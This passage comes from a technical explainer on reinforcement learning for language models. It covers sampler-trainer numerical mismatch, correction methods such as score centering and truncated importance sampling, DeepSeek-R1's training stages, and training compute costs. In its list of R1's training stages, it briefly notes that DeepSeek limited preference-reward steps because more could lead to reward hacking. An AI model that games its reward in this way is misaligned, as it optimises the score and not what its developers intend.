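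Even without any lag, the two engines rarely compute the same probabilities. This *training-inference mismatch* comes mainly from rounding. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 2, bfloat16 values are 0.015625 apart. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 twice leaves 2, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.015625, and the total is then 2.015625. An engine that groups the terms of a long sum differently can therefore get a different result from the same weights.

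Two common ways of saving computation widen the gap between the sampler and the trainer. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can send the token to different experts. *Quantization* stores numbers with fewer bits to make sampling faster. According to LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), combining an 8-bit sampler with a 16-bit trainer caused larger discrepancies in larger mixture-of-experts models.

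To separate mismatch from lag, a developer can have the trainer score a batch with the same weights that sampled it. Every importance ratio should then be 1, so any deviation comes from mismatch.

### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose the trainer gives every sampled token a probability 1.001 times as high as the sampler does. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the ratio is

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

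If the errors had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel. Their logarithms would typically add up to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$, which changes the ratio by only about 10%. The risk therefore depends on how often the errors have the same sign.

*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) recorded the sampler's and trainer's probabilities while training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. A sampler more often picks tokens that it rates higher than the trainer does, so the trainer's log-probabilities for the sampled tokens are lower on average. This one-sided difference was only 7 to 10% of the average absolute difference per token, but it adds up along an answer. Over long answers, the total difference was three times as large as when both engines only scored finished text.

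The typical mismatch on one token was also 65 to 96% as large as the change that one training step made to a token's log-probability. An error of this size matters because importance ratios are supposed to measure how much the model has changed.

In principle, the ratio itself corrects for everything. Write $\mu$ for the policy that produced the samples. Then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

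because multiplying by the ratio cancels $\mu$'s probability and restores the current model's. This method, *importance sampling*, is exact for whole answers, but a weight of 22,000 would let one answer drown out the rest of the batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stable Asynchrony*, find that stale samples can have this effect in REINFORCE and GRPO, with a small fraction of them dominating the updates.

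Most software therefore weights each token by its own ratio. This keeps the weights manageable but doesn't correct for how the sampler's earlier choices changed the text before the token. Rare tokens can also still have large ratios.

### Giving every answer a reward of 1

In Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, the constant reward produced an average update of zero only because the samples came from the current model. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) applies the same test to samples from a slightly different model.

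Return to the model that opens its answer with "So" or "Thus". Suppose the trainer gives each word a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives "So" 0.52 because of rounding. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, sampling "So" raises its logit by 0.5 and sampling "Thus" lowers it by 0.5. The average change is

$$0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

which is exactly the difference between the two probabilities of "So". The update pulls the trainer toward the sampler, although neither word is better.

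With a fixed sampler, the trainer's probability for "So" would settle at 0.52. But the software copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler, and the rounding error returns. After one average step, the probability of "So" is 0.51 in the trainer and 0.53 in the refreshed sampler. If the error in the logits stays the same, the trainer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in about 85 steps.

The same thing happens alongside real learning. Let $A$ be the advantage, $s$ the score of the next token, and $\bar s$ the average score over the sampler's choices at that position. From the definition of covariance,

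$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(A, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The signal measures which tokens were associated with higher rewards. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, and it disappears when the two engines assign the same token probabilities, because $\bar s$ is then zero.

A group baseline reduces drift but does not remove it. The advantages then average zero over all answers to a prompt, but not at each point within an answer. In the primes example, the chance of success is 0.2 at the start and 0.6 after a correct list. With a baseline of 0.2, the average advantage after that list is +0.4, so drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler on every later token, whether or not the token affects success. After a mistake, the average advantage is negative, and drift pushes the trainer away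 from the sampler. A perfect critic would cancel drift on average, because it would bring the average advantage to zero at every position.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation on Countdown with Qwen3-1.7B, after adding a small artificial error to the sampler's weights. When they refreshed the sampler from the trainer, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable and group-centered rewards the most stable. When the sampler never changed, only rewards of 1 and 0 trained stably. This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning can use text from a different model while reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors, since fine-tuning examples stay the same but a refreshed sampler changes with the trainer.

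### Score centering

The remedy Marek and Ryabinin propose, *score centering*, subtracts the average score directly:

$$\tilde s = s - \bar s$$

In the example, "So" now contributes $0.5 - 0.02 = 0.48$ and "Thus" contributes $-0.5 - 0.02 = -0.52$. The average of these contributions, weighted by the sampler's probabilities, is zero.

Score centering removes a bias that exists only off-policy, whereas a baseline reduces noise. It also avoids random weights, because the correction for a given text so far is the same whichever token the sampler picks.

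Score centering subtracts the *sampler's* probabilities in the gradient at the logits, whereas an ordinary update subtracts the *trainer's*. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampler Replay* that this is equivalent to inserting the sampler's logits into the trainer's forward pass while still backpropagating through the trainer.

The exact correction requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities takes 608 kilobytes per position, or about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the full set sums to 1. The approximation performed as well as the full calculation and changed running time by at most 1%.

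The experiments compared corrections using the same REINFORCE objective, with group-centered rewards and one update per batch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with three levels of artificial error in the sampler's weights. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which caps each token's importance ratio, was stable at the lowest level but collapsed at the other two, at around steps 180 and 40. At the highest level, only methods that included score centering were stable.

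They then tested three quantized samplers with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The *KV cache* in the table holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the sampler does not have to recompute them.

| Sampler | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | Similar | Similar |
| Same, with a 4-bit KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
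| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are accuracies on the training problems. Score centering was clearly better only with the most heavily quantized sampler, and even there accuracy stayed below that of the mildest setting.

The methods ranked differently when the samples were stale. When Qwen3-0.6B's sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best in combination with importance sampling. Drift is only part of the problem in this case, because the signal also comes from samples drawn from an older version of the model, which importance sampling partly corrects. PPO and DAPO did not collapse with stale samples, but they did under quantization.

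Marek and Ryabinin used severe errors because milder ones did not separate the best methods within a few hours of compute. They expect mild mismatch to cause the same problems in longer runs, but did not test this directly. Aghajohari and colleagues call the 30-billion-parameter test somewhat unrealistic. In their reproduction, quantizing the cache without the usual safeguards cut the untrained model's accuracy from 37% to 4%, and the 1,024-token limit was far too short for this kind of base model.

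Aghajohari and colleagues also argue that training should improve the sampler, since users receive its answers, and that the trainer need only provide a good gradient for it. Their method replays the sampler's internal states as well as its logits. On GSM8K with a 4-bit cache, Qwen3-0.6B-Base collapsed under score centering but kept improving with this method. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.9% after 600 steps with replay, compared with 45.6% with score centering, but the replay run also gave less weight to tokens on which the sampler's and trainer's internal states differed most.

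These results weaken the claim that drift alone explains the instability. Correcting the output probabilities does not correct the internal values the gradient passes through. Fuller replay requires the sampler to record those values for every token. In the 30-billion-parameter reproduction, it only reached the same level as score centering, and did so later.

### Caps, cut-offs and whole-answer ratios

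Most other corrections limit the importance ratio. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS) in 2025 after finding that using separate engines for sampling and training makes nominally on-policy training off-policy. Several training libraries adopted it, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. MiniMax introduced CISPO with its M1 model the same year. CISPO also caps the ratio but keeps the token's gradient.

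Suppose the trainer gives a rare token probability 0.01 and the sampler gives it 0.002. The correct weight is $0.01 / 0.002 = 5$, which makes up for the token being sampled too rarely. Capping the weight at 2 limits the noise from such tokens, but this token then counts for $0.002 \times 2 = 0.004$ instead of 0.01, so some drift returns.

The table compares this cap with other rules. Each entry is the weight on the score before multiplying by the advantage. "Correct" means a positive advantage and "wrong" a negative one.

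| Rule | Ratio 2.5, correct | Ratio 2.5, wrong | Ratio 0.4, correct | Ratio 0.4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TIS and CISPO, capped at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| IcePop, limits 0.5 and 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tapered off-policy REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

*IcePop* excludes tokens whose ratio lies outside its limits. This keeps the largest mismatches out of the update but also discards any useful signal from those tokens. PPO's clipping was meant to limit how far the model moves on one batch, but it works the same way whether the ratio changed because the model moved or because of a rounding error.

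*Tapered off-policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues in 2025, applies its ratio to whole answers. Correct answers keep a weight of 1 however old they are, while a wrong answer's weight shrinks as the current model becomes less likely to write it. Without this reduction, old wrong answers would keep changing the model's parameters long after it stopped writing them, which can drive their log-probabilities down without limit. However, giving correct answers full weight pulls the model toward whichever sampler wrote them.

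*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team proposed in 2025, also judges whole answers, but it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

For the answer whose 10,000 ratios are all 1.001, the mean is 1.001, while the product is about 22,000. GSPO's limits on the mean are typically 0.9997 and 1.0004, so it would drop this answer if the answer were correct. Averaging prevents exponential growth with length and gives every token in an answer the same ratio, but the exact correction requires the product.

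The blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* nonetheless favors ratios for whole answers, arguing that they give a consistent estimator, whose noise more compute can reduce, whereas per-token ratios become inconsistent at high policy lag. It also concludes that no current fix is robust at high lag.

The need for correction is clear outside short mathematical problems. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that plain REINFORCE worked for single-turn reasoning but deteriorated when agents were trained asynchronously at large scale, and it recommends truncated importance sampling.

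### Making the two engines agree

Switching both engines from bfloat16 to fp16 greatly reduces mismatch, though it doesn't eliminate it. This is a simple change. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but fp16 has three more bits of precision, so it rounds eight times as finely. However, fp16 can't represent numbers much above 65,000, so large values may overflow. LMSYS instead used 8-bit numbers in both engines, which removed the discrepancy due to quantization and made training faster.

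Exact agreement also requires adding numbers in the same order. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a processor. Ordinary kernels may split a sum differently when the number of answers changes. *Batch-invariant* kernels always use the same order, but lose some of the speed that comes from adapting to the workload.

Zhang and colleagues built such a system for 64 Google TPU processors. They fix the order of additions within and between processors, and the trainer reuses the serving engine's forward calculation. To find where a discrepancy enters, they compare three calculations: writing an answer token by token, rereading the finished answer in the serving engine, and scoring it in the trainer. The discrepancy is inside the serving engine if the first two differ, and at the boundary with the trainer if the last two do.

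In an earlier demonstration, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* compared two runs of Qwen3 1.7B over 100 steps. The run with matching kernels earned a higher reward.

### Correct the mismatch or remove it?

Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to remove the mismatch completely because doing so would slow sampling too much. Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest figures for this view. They measured existing systems that force both engines to add numbers in the same order. These systems lost up to 91% of training throughput, which would make a run take 11 times as long. That worst case includes the slowdown from turning off forms of parallel processing that the system does not support.

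Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that the training and sampling engines can be made to agree without losing too much throughput. In an earlier test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they made the engines agree bit for bit and lost 8.7% of sampling throughput. They distinguish policy lag, which changes smoothly and which uncapped importance sampling can correct, from kernel mismatch, which fluctuates and remains after that correction. They say that once the kernels agree, per-token importance sampling needs no cap or rule for rejecting samples.

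*REINFORCE Zero*, from NVIDIA Research and Inferact, combines aligned kernels with this plain correction. Training was stable for 20,000 updates, with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and 64 on tool-use tasks. Training-step throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training with aligned kernels. The stable training is evidence that per-token ratios need not fail at high lag, although one successful setup does not show that they work generally.

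The tests behind the two positions differ in ways that make their figures hard to compare.

| | Score centering | REINFORCE Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical mismatch | Deliberately large | None |
| Policy lag | None, or new sampler weights every 64 steps | 2, 8 and 64 |
| Length of run | 800 steps for the 30B model | 20,000 updates |
| Main comparison | Other corrections | Synchronous training |

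Both runs used aligned kernels, so the factor of 2.40 measures the benefit of asynchrony, not the overhead of alignment. The 8.7% figure measures that overhead for sampling with one model, while the 91% figure is for training in the worst of several older systems. The two studies' lags of 64 aren't equivalent either. In Marek and Ryabinin's test, the lag grew from 0 to 63 before each refresh, and how far a model moves in 64 updates depends on the learning rate.

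A sampler quantized to 4 bits can't agree exactly with a 16-bit trainer, so a developer who needs one to save compute has to either correct for the difference or train at the same precision.

Zhu and colleagues weaken the main argument for tolerating mismatch at equal precision, which is that removing it slows training. Their system, Unimatch, lets each engine keep its own way of dividing work among processors. Where possible, each processor calculates complete outputs, so combining them requires no addition. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts partial results to integers, whose sum does not depend on the order of addition. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines. Corrections can slow training more, adding up to 47% to step time in the same team's measurements, though score centering added almost nothing in Marek and Ryabinin's.

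The team also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base without policy lag for 300 steps on mathematical problems. With the unmodified engines, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, and truncated importance sampling did not prevent a collapse. With Unimatch, the model kept improving. The failures occurred without artificial errors, so these runs are closer to ordinary training than the score-centering tests. But they cover only one training recipe, and no other team has yet reproduced the speed.

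On current evidence, aligned kernels look like the better choice when the hardware and model support them and both engines use the same precision. Policy lag is then the only mismatch left to correct, and debugging is easier because any ratio other than 1 on a fresh batch indicates an error. For a quantized sampler, score centering is a sensible default, with importance sampling added when the samples are also stale. This combination needs testing, because Aghajohari and colleagues found that adding truncated importance sampling (TIS) often slowed learning when quantization was the main problem.

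### Signs of an approaching collapse

A run can look healthy for hundreds of steps before it fails. In Zhu and colleagues' unmodified run, accuracy peaked near step 220 and then collapsed. Several measurements can give earlier warning:

- The average absolute difference between the engines' log-probabilities rises. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) reports a steady value of about 0.028 per token in a run without problems, so an upward trend is more informative than a small nonzero value.
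- The differences increasingly share a sign. In Zhu and colleagues' run, the one-sided part grew from 7–10% of the average difference to 51% at the onset of collapse.
- Clipping discards a large share of the tokens. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run of the GLM-5.2 model in which clipping removed about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with aligned kernels clipped none and stayed stable.
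- A few answers with very large ratios supply most of the gradient, so successive updates become erratic.

The KL divergence between the engines is another common measure, but a low value does not prove that the mismatch is harmless. In the GLM-5.2 run, it was only about 0.013. vLLM also cites work from ByteDance in which mismatch distorted contributions to the loss before the KL estimate changed.

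When these measurements worsen, rescoring a fresh batch with unchanged weights shows whether the engines disagree. If they agree, policy lag is the remaining possible cause. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* recommends starting with a queue that keeps the lag to about one step, and lengthening the queue only if the trainer is waiting for samples.

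## Planning a full run: its stages and its cost

One step of a current training run fits in a few lines of pseudocode. This version combines REINFORCE with a group baseline, a filter for uninformative prompts and a cap on the importance ratio.

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    sample G answers with the sampler's copy of the model,
        recording the probability q of every sampled token
    r[i] = verifier(x, answer i)        for i = 1 ... G
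    if all r[i] are equal: skip this prompt
    A[i] = r[i] - mean(r)

loss = 0
for every token of every remaining answer i:
    p = probability of the token under the trainer's model
    w = min(p / q, cap), treated as a constant
    loss = loss - A[i] * w * log(p) / N

backpropagate the loss; the optimizer changes the weights
copy the new weights to the sampler
```

$N$ is a constant, such as the number of answers times the maximum length. Because $w$ is treated as a constant, each token contributes its advantage times $w$ times its score to the gradient. If the sampler and trainer assign identical probabilities, every $w$ is 1, and the loop is Williams's episodic rule with the group's average reward as the baseline.

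### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The rest of a plan is mostly numbers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives them for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known run of this kind. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The starting model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek applied GRPO to it without supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags.

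| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Answers per question | 16 |
| Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens, doubled to 65,536 at step 8,200 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Steps | 10,400 |

On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the length limit doubled, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

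DeepSeek's run was not strictly on-policy. It generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so by the last batch, the model that had generated the answers was 15 updates old. DeepSeek also kept a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's changes without keeping it close to its starting point.

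The run used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers to 333,000 questions (counting repeated questions). Guo and colleagues call this 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. They list only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. That list may apply only to the later R1. It leaves out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to check.

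The paper's description of the run as "pure" reinforcement learning needs some qualification, because DeepSeek-V3-Base had already trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones.

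### Why R1 added supervised stages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its training problems all had checkable answers, so it was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept correct and readable ones, and had annotators and another model rewrite them in a conversational style.
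2. Reinforcement learning with verifiers, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. This extra reward slightly lowered performance.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a figure given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. These combined the best answers from the second stage with examples of other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on both checkable problems and general requests, with learned reward models for the general ones. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

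| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programs) | IFEval (instructions) | AlpacaEval (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on a Chinese high-school olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). The extra stages mainly made the model better at programming, following instructions and writing answers that people like.

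In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, Guo and colleagues set the clip limit $\epsilon$ to 10, far above PPO's usual 0.2. This allows importance ratios from −9 to 11, but a ratio can't be negative, so clipping affects only answers that have become more than 11 times as likely. They warn that a lower limit can remove the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse. Ahmadian and colleagues had also found clipping unnecessary in preference training.

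### An open recipe from late 2025

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Its reasoning models go through more stages of training before RLVR than R1-Zero did. After pretraining, they get mid-training on text that includes worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. RLVR comes last and covers mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat.

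The update rule is GRPO with most of the fixes that researchers had proposed during the year. It adds truncated importance sampling and three changes from DAPO (dynamic sampling, token-level loss and clip-higher), and it removes the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

A month later the institute released Olmo 3.1, after continuing the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The extension added about five points on AIME. Continuing the run was evidently still worthwhile, though each extra point took roughly 23,000 GPU-hours.

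Later developers followed a similar order. Microsoft AI (2026) emphasized science, mathematics and code in the mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining of a programming model, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

### At most one bit per answer

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute per unit of learning because a verdict of 1 or 0 carries, on average, at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. This average is the verdict's entropy, which weights the information in a success and in a failure by how often each occurs.

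| | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Information in a success | 1 bit | 6.6 bits |
| Information in a failure | 1 bit | 0.014 bits |
| Average per answer | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Answers needed per bit | 1 | 12 |

On a hard problem, a success is very informative, but the model has to write about a hundred answers to get one.

Imitation supplies far more information per example than verdicts do. If a worked solution has 5,000 tokens, and the model's probabilities for them correspond to an average of 0.5 bits per token, the solution contains 2,500 bits that the model could not predict. To get as much information from verdicts, the model would need at least 2,500 answers judged at a success rate of 0.5, and about 31,000 at a success rate of 0.01.

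R1-Zero's rewards gave it little information to learn from. Each of its 5.3 million answers was marked correct or incorrect, which provides at most 5.3 million bits in total, or about 0.67 megabytes. That is at most one bit for every 126,000 weights. The format check can add at most another bit per answer.

If training adds so little information, it may not need to adjust many numbers. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

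$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so the adapter contains only 8,192 numbers.

John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab tested such adapters in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on math problems. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per verdict, that is at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 3 million parameters. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning on large supervised datasets, as expected from the information argument. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that models trained with LoRA often produce lower-quality output than models fine-tuned in the usual way.

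These results fit the argument without proving it. An adapter might also suffice because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that the base model already has, whatever the number of bits.

Counting bits also ignores their content. Many of the 2,500 bits in the worked solution concern its wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "So" or "Thus". A verdict concerns only whether the model's own answer is right. If the model keeps including 1 among the primes, a verdict of 0 penalizes that mistake, while another solution by someone else may never address it. A one-bit verdict may therefore help the model more than many bits of imitation. R1-Zero is good evidence for this, since its AIME score rose 62 points during training on less than a megabyte of verdicts.

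In the first stage of R1's training, the base model learned to imitate thousands of examples, many of them derived from R1-Zero's successful answers. This raised its AIME score to 59.0, from 15.6 with R1-Zero's prompt. Finding good reasoning by trial and error may take a lot of compute, but once one model has found it, another can copy much of it with little compute. Reinforcement learning is therefore most worth the compute where good examples do not yet exist.

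### Predicting what more compute will buy

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether a short run can predict the result of a long one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ the starting accuracy and $A$ the ceiling that accuracy approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

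The curve shows why short comparisons can mislead. Suppose two recipes start at 30% with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 500 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first recipe is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours, at 43% versus 40%, but behind after 20,000, at almost 50% versus 57%.

In the experiments, some choices changed the ceiling and others mainly changed how fast training approached it:

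- Larger models, longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling. So did replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO's or GSPO's, and calculating the final layer's output in 32-bit precision.
- The way of averaging the loss, the normalization of advantages, the order of the problems and the scheme for asynchronous sampling mostly affected speed.

The change in precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The change reduces the mismatch between the two engines' token probabilities, so this result agrees with the evidence that small rounding errors can do large damage. Normalization has been debated much more, but it made little difference to the ceiling.

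The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to results from the first half of the run closely predicted those from the second. Such predictions can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but this one covered only new problems of the same kind as those in training, so it isn't a guide to how well the model will do on other tasks. A developer also can't estimate the performance ceiling reliably until progress has begun to slow, and reaching that point takes a good deal of compute.

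### When reinforcement learning outgrew pretraining

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 added little to the cost of an expensive base model. Figures collected by Lambert show that by late 2026, some developers used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
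| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

Beam, Reflection AI's first open model, has 501 billion parameters. The company wants it to finish each task in fewer tokens than other models of its size (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). According to Lambert, Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. The reinforcement learning used more than 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero. The first Inkling model, which came between the two, used more than 30 million, according to Sebastian Raschka.

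The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate because Thinking Machines Lab reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains to both "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run", and both contribute to the ratio. The model's reinforcement learning used only about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, though probably on faster processors, and its pretraining took less than three days.

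The same shift appears across whole companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in a chart that Lambert reproduces, that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the latest quarters are projections.

Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours overstates its share of the arithmetic, because GPU-hours count idle and busy processors alike. Pretraining keeps processors busy by handling long stretches of text in parallel. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling one token after another, which uses far less of the processors' capacity. Some processors also sit idle waiting for the slowest answer to finish (NVIDIA, 2026).

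If, hypothetically, pretraining used 40% of the processors' capacity and reinforcement learning averaged 5%, a GPU-hour of pretraining would do eight times as much arithmetic as one of reinforcement learning. Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would then be about 0.2 in arithmetic. GPU-hours are still the right unit for a budget, because a developer pays for idle processors too.

### A 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71

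Small runs have become very cheap. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in under eight hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, for $4.71. Among the released models trained from the same base model, the next cheapest cost about $54. PocketRL's model averaged 43.0% across six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for the released models.

The saving comes mainly from memory. Standard training keeps several versions of the weights, plus the optimizer's records for each one.

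| Stored in memory | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for sampling, 16-bit | 14.2 GiB | Shared with training |
| Weights for training, 16-bit | 14.2 GiB | 14.2 GiB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 28.4 GiB | None |
| Rounding remainders | None | 3.0 GiB |
| Optimizer's records | 56.7 GiB | 0.6 GiB |
| Total | 113 GiB | 18 GiB |

Training keeps the precise copy because updates in reinforcement learning are often too small to change a 16-bit weight. For example, rounding erases an update of 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight near 2. PocketRL stores the lost amount in four extra bits per weight, in units of one sixteenth of the gap between neighbouring values, and adds it to the next update. After about eight additions, the weight moves to the next value. When Chung and Du trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without storing the lost amounts, its accuracy on MATH-500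 was 60.9% instead of 69.1%.

To shrink the optimizer's stored state, PocketRL keeps only the part of each layer's gradient that lies along a small number of directions. It chooses these from the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most, and refits them during training. On the smaller model, 128 directions chosen this way preserved 45% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 7% for random directions. Using random directions instead lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 55.4%. A small set of adjustable numbers can thus be enough for reinforcement learning if the directions are chosen well.

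Training with full gradients did worse, averaging 40.1% on the six benchmarks at the 7-billion-parameter scale. Chung and Du suspect that compression filters out some of the noise in the sampled rewards. But the optimizer also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

The low price excludes Alibaba's pretraining of the base model and any failed attempts. The cost comparisons between software packages limited answers to 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's initial limit. PocketRL trained a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on four of the same cards for about $24 per 100 steps, and 100 steps raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 80.9% to 94.3%.

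### Optimizer settings

The Adam optimizer takes up half the memory used in standard training because it keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Some developers may not need it. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that stochastic gradient descent, essentially Williams's original update, can match or beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, in RLVR. They also found no consistent benefit from *momentum*, which means updating weights with an average of past gradients instead of only the latest one.

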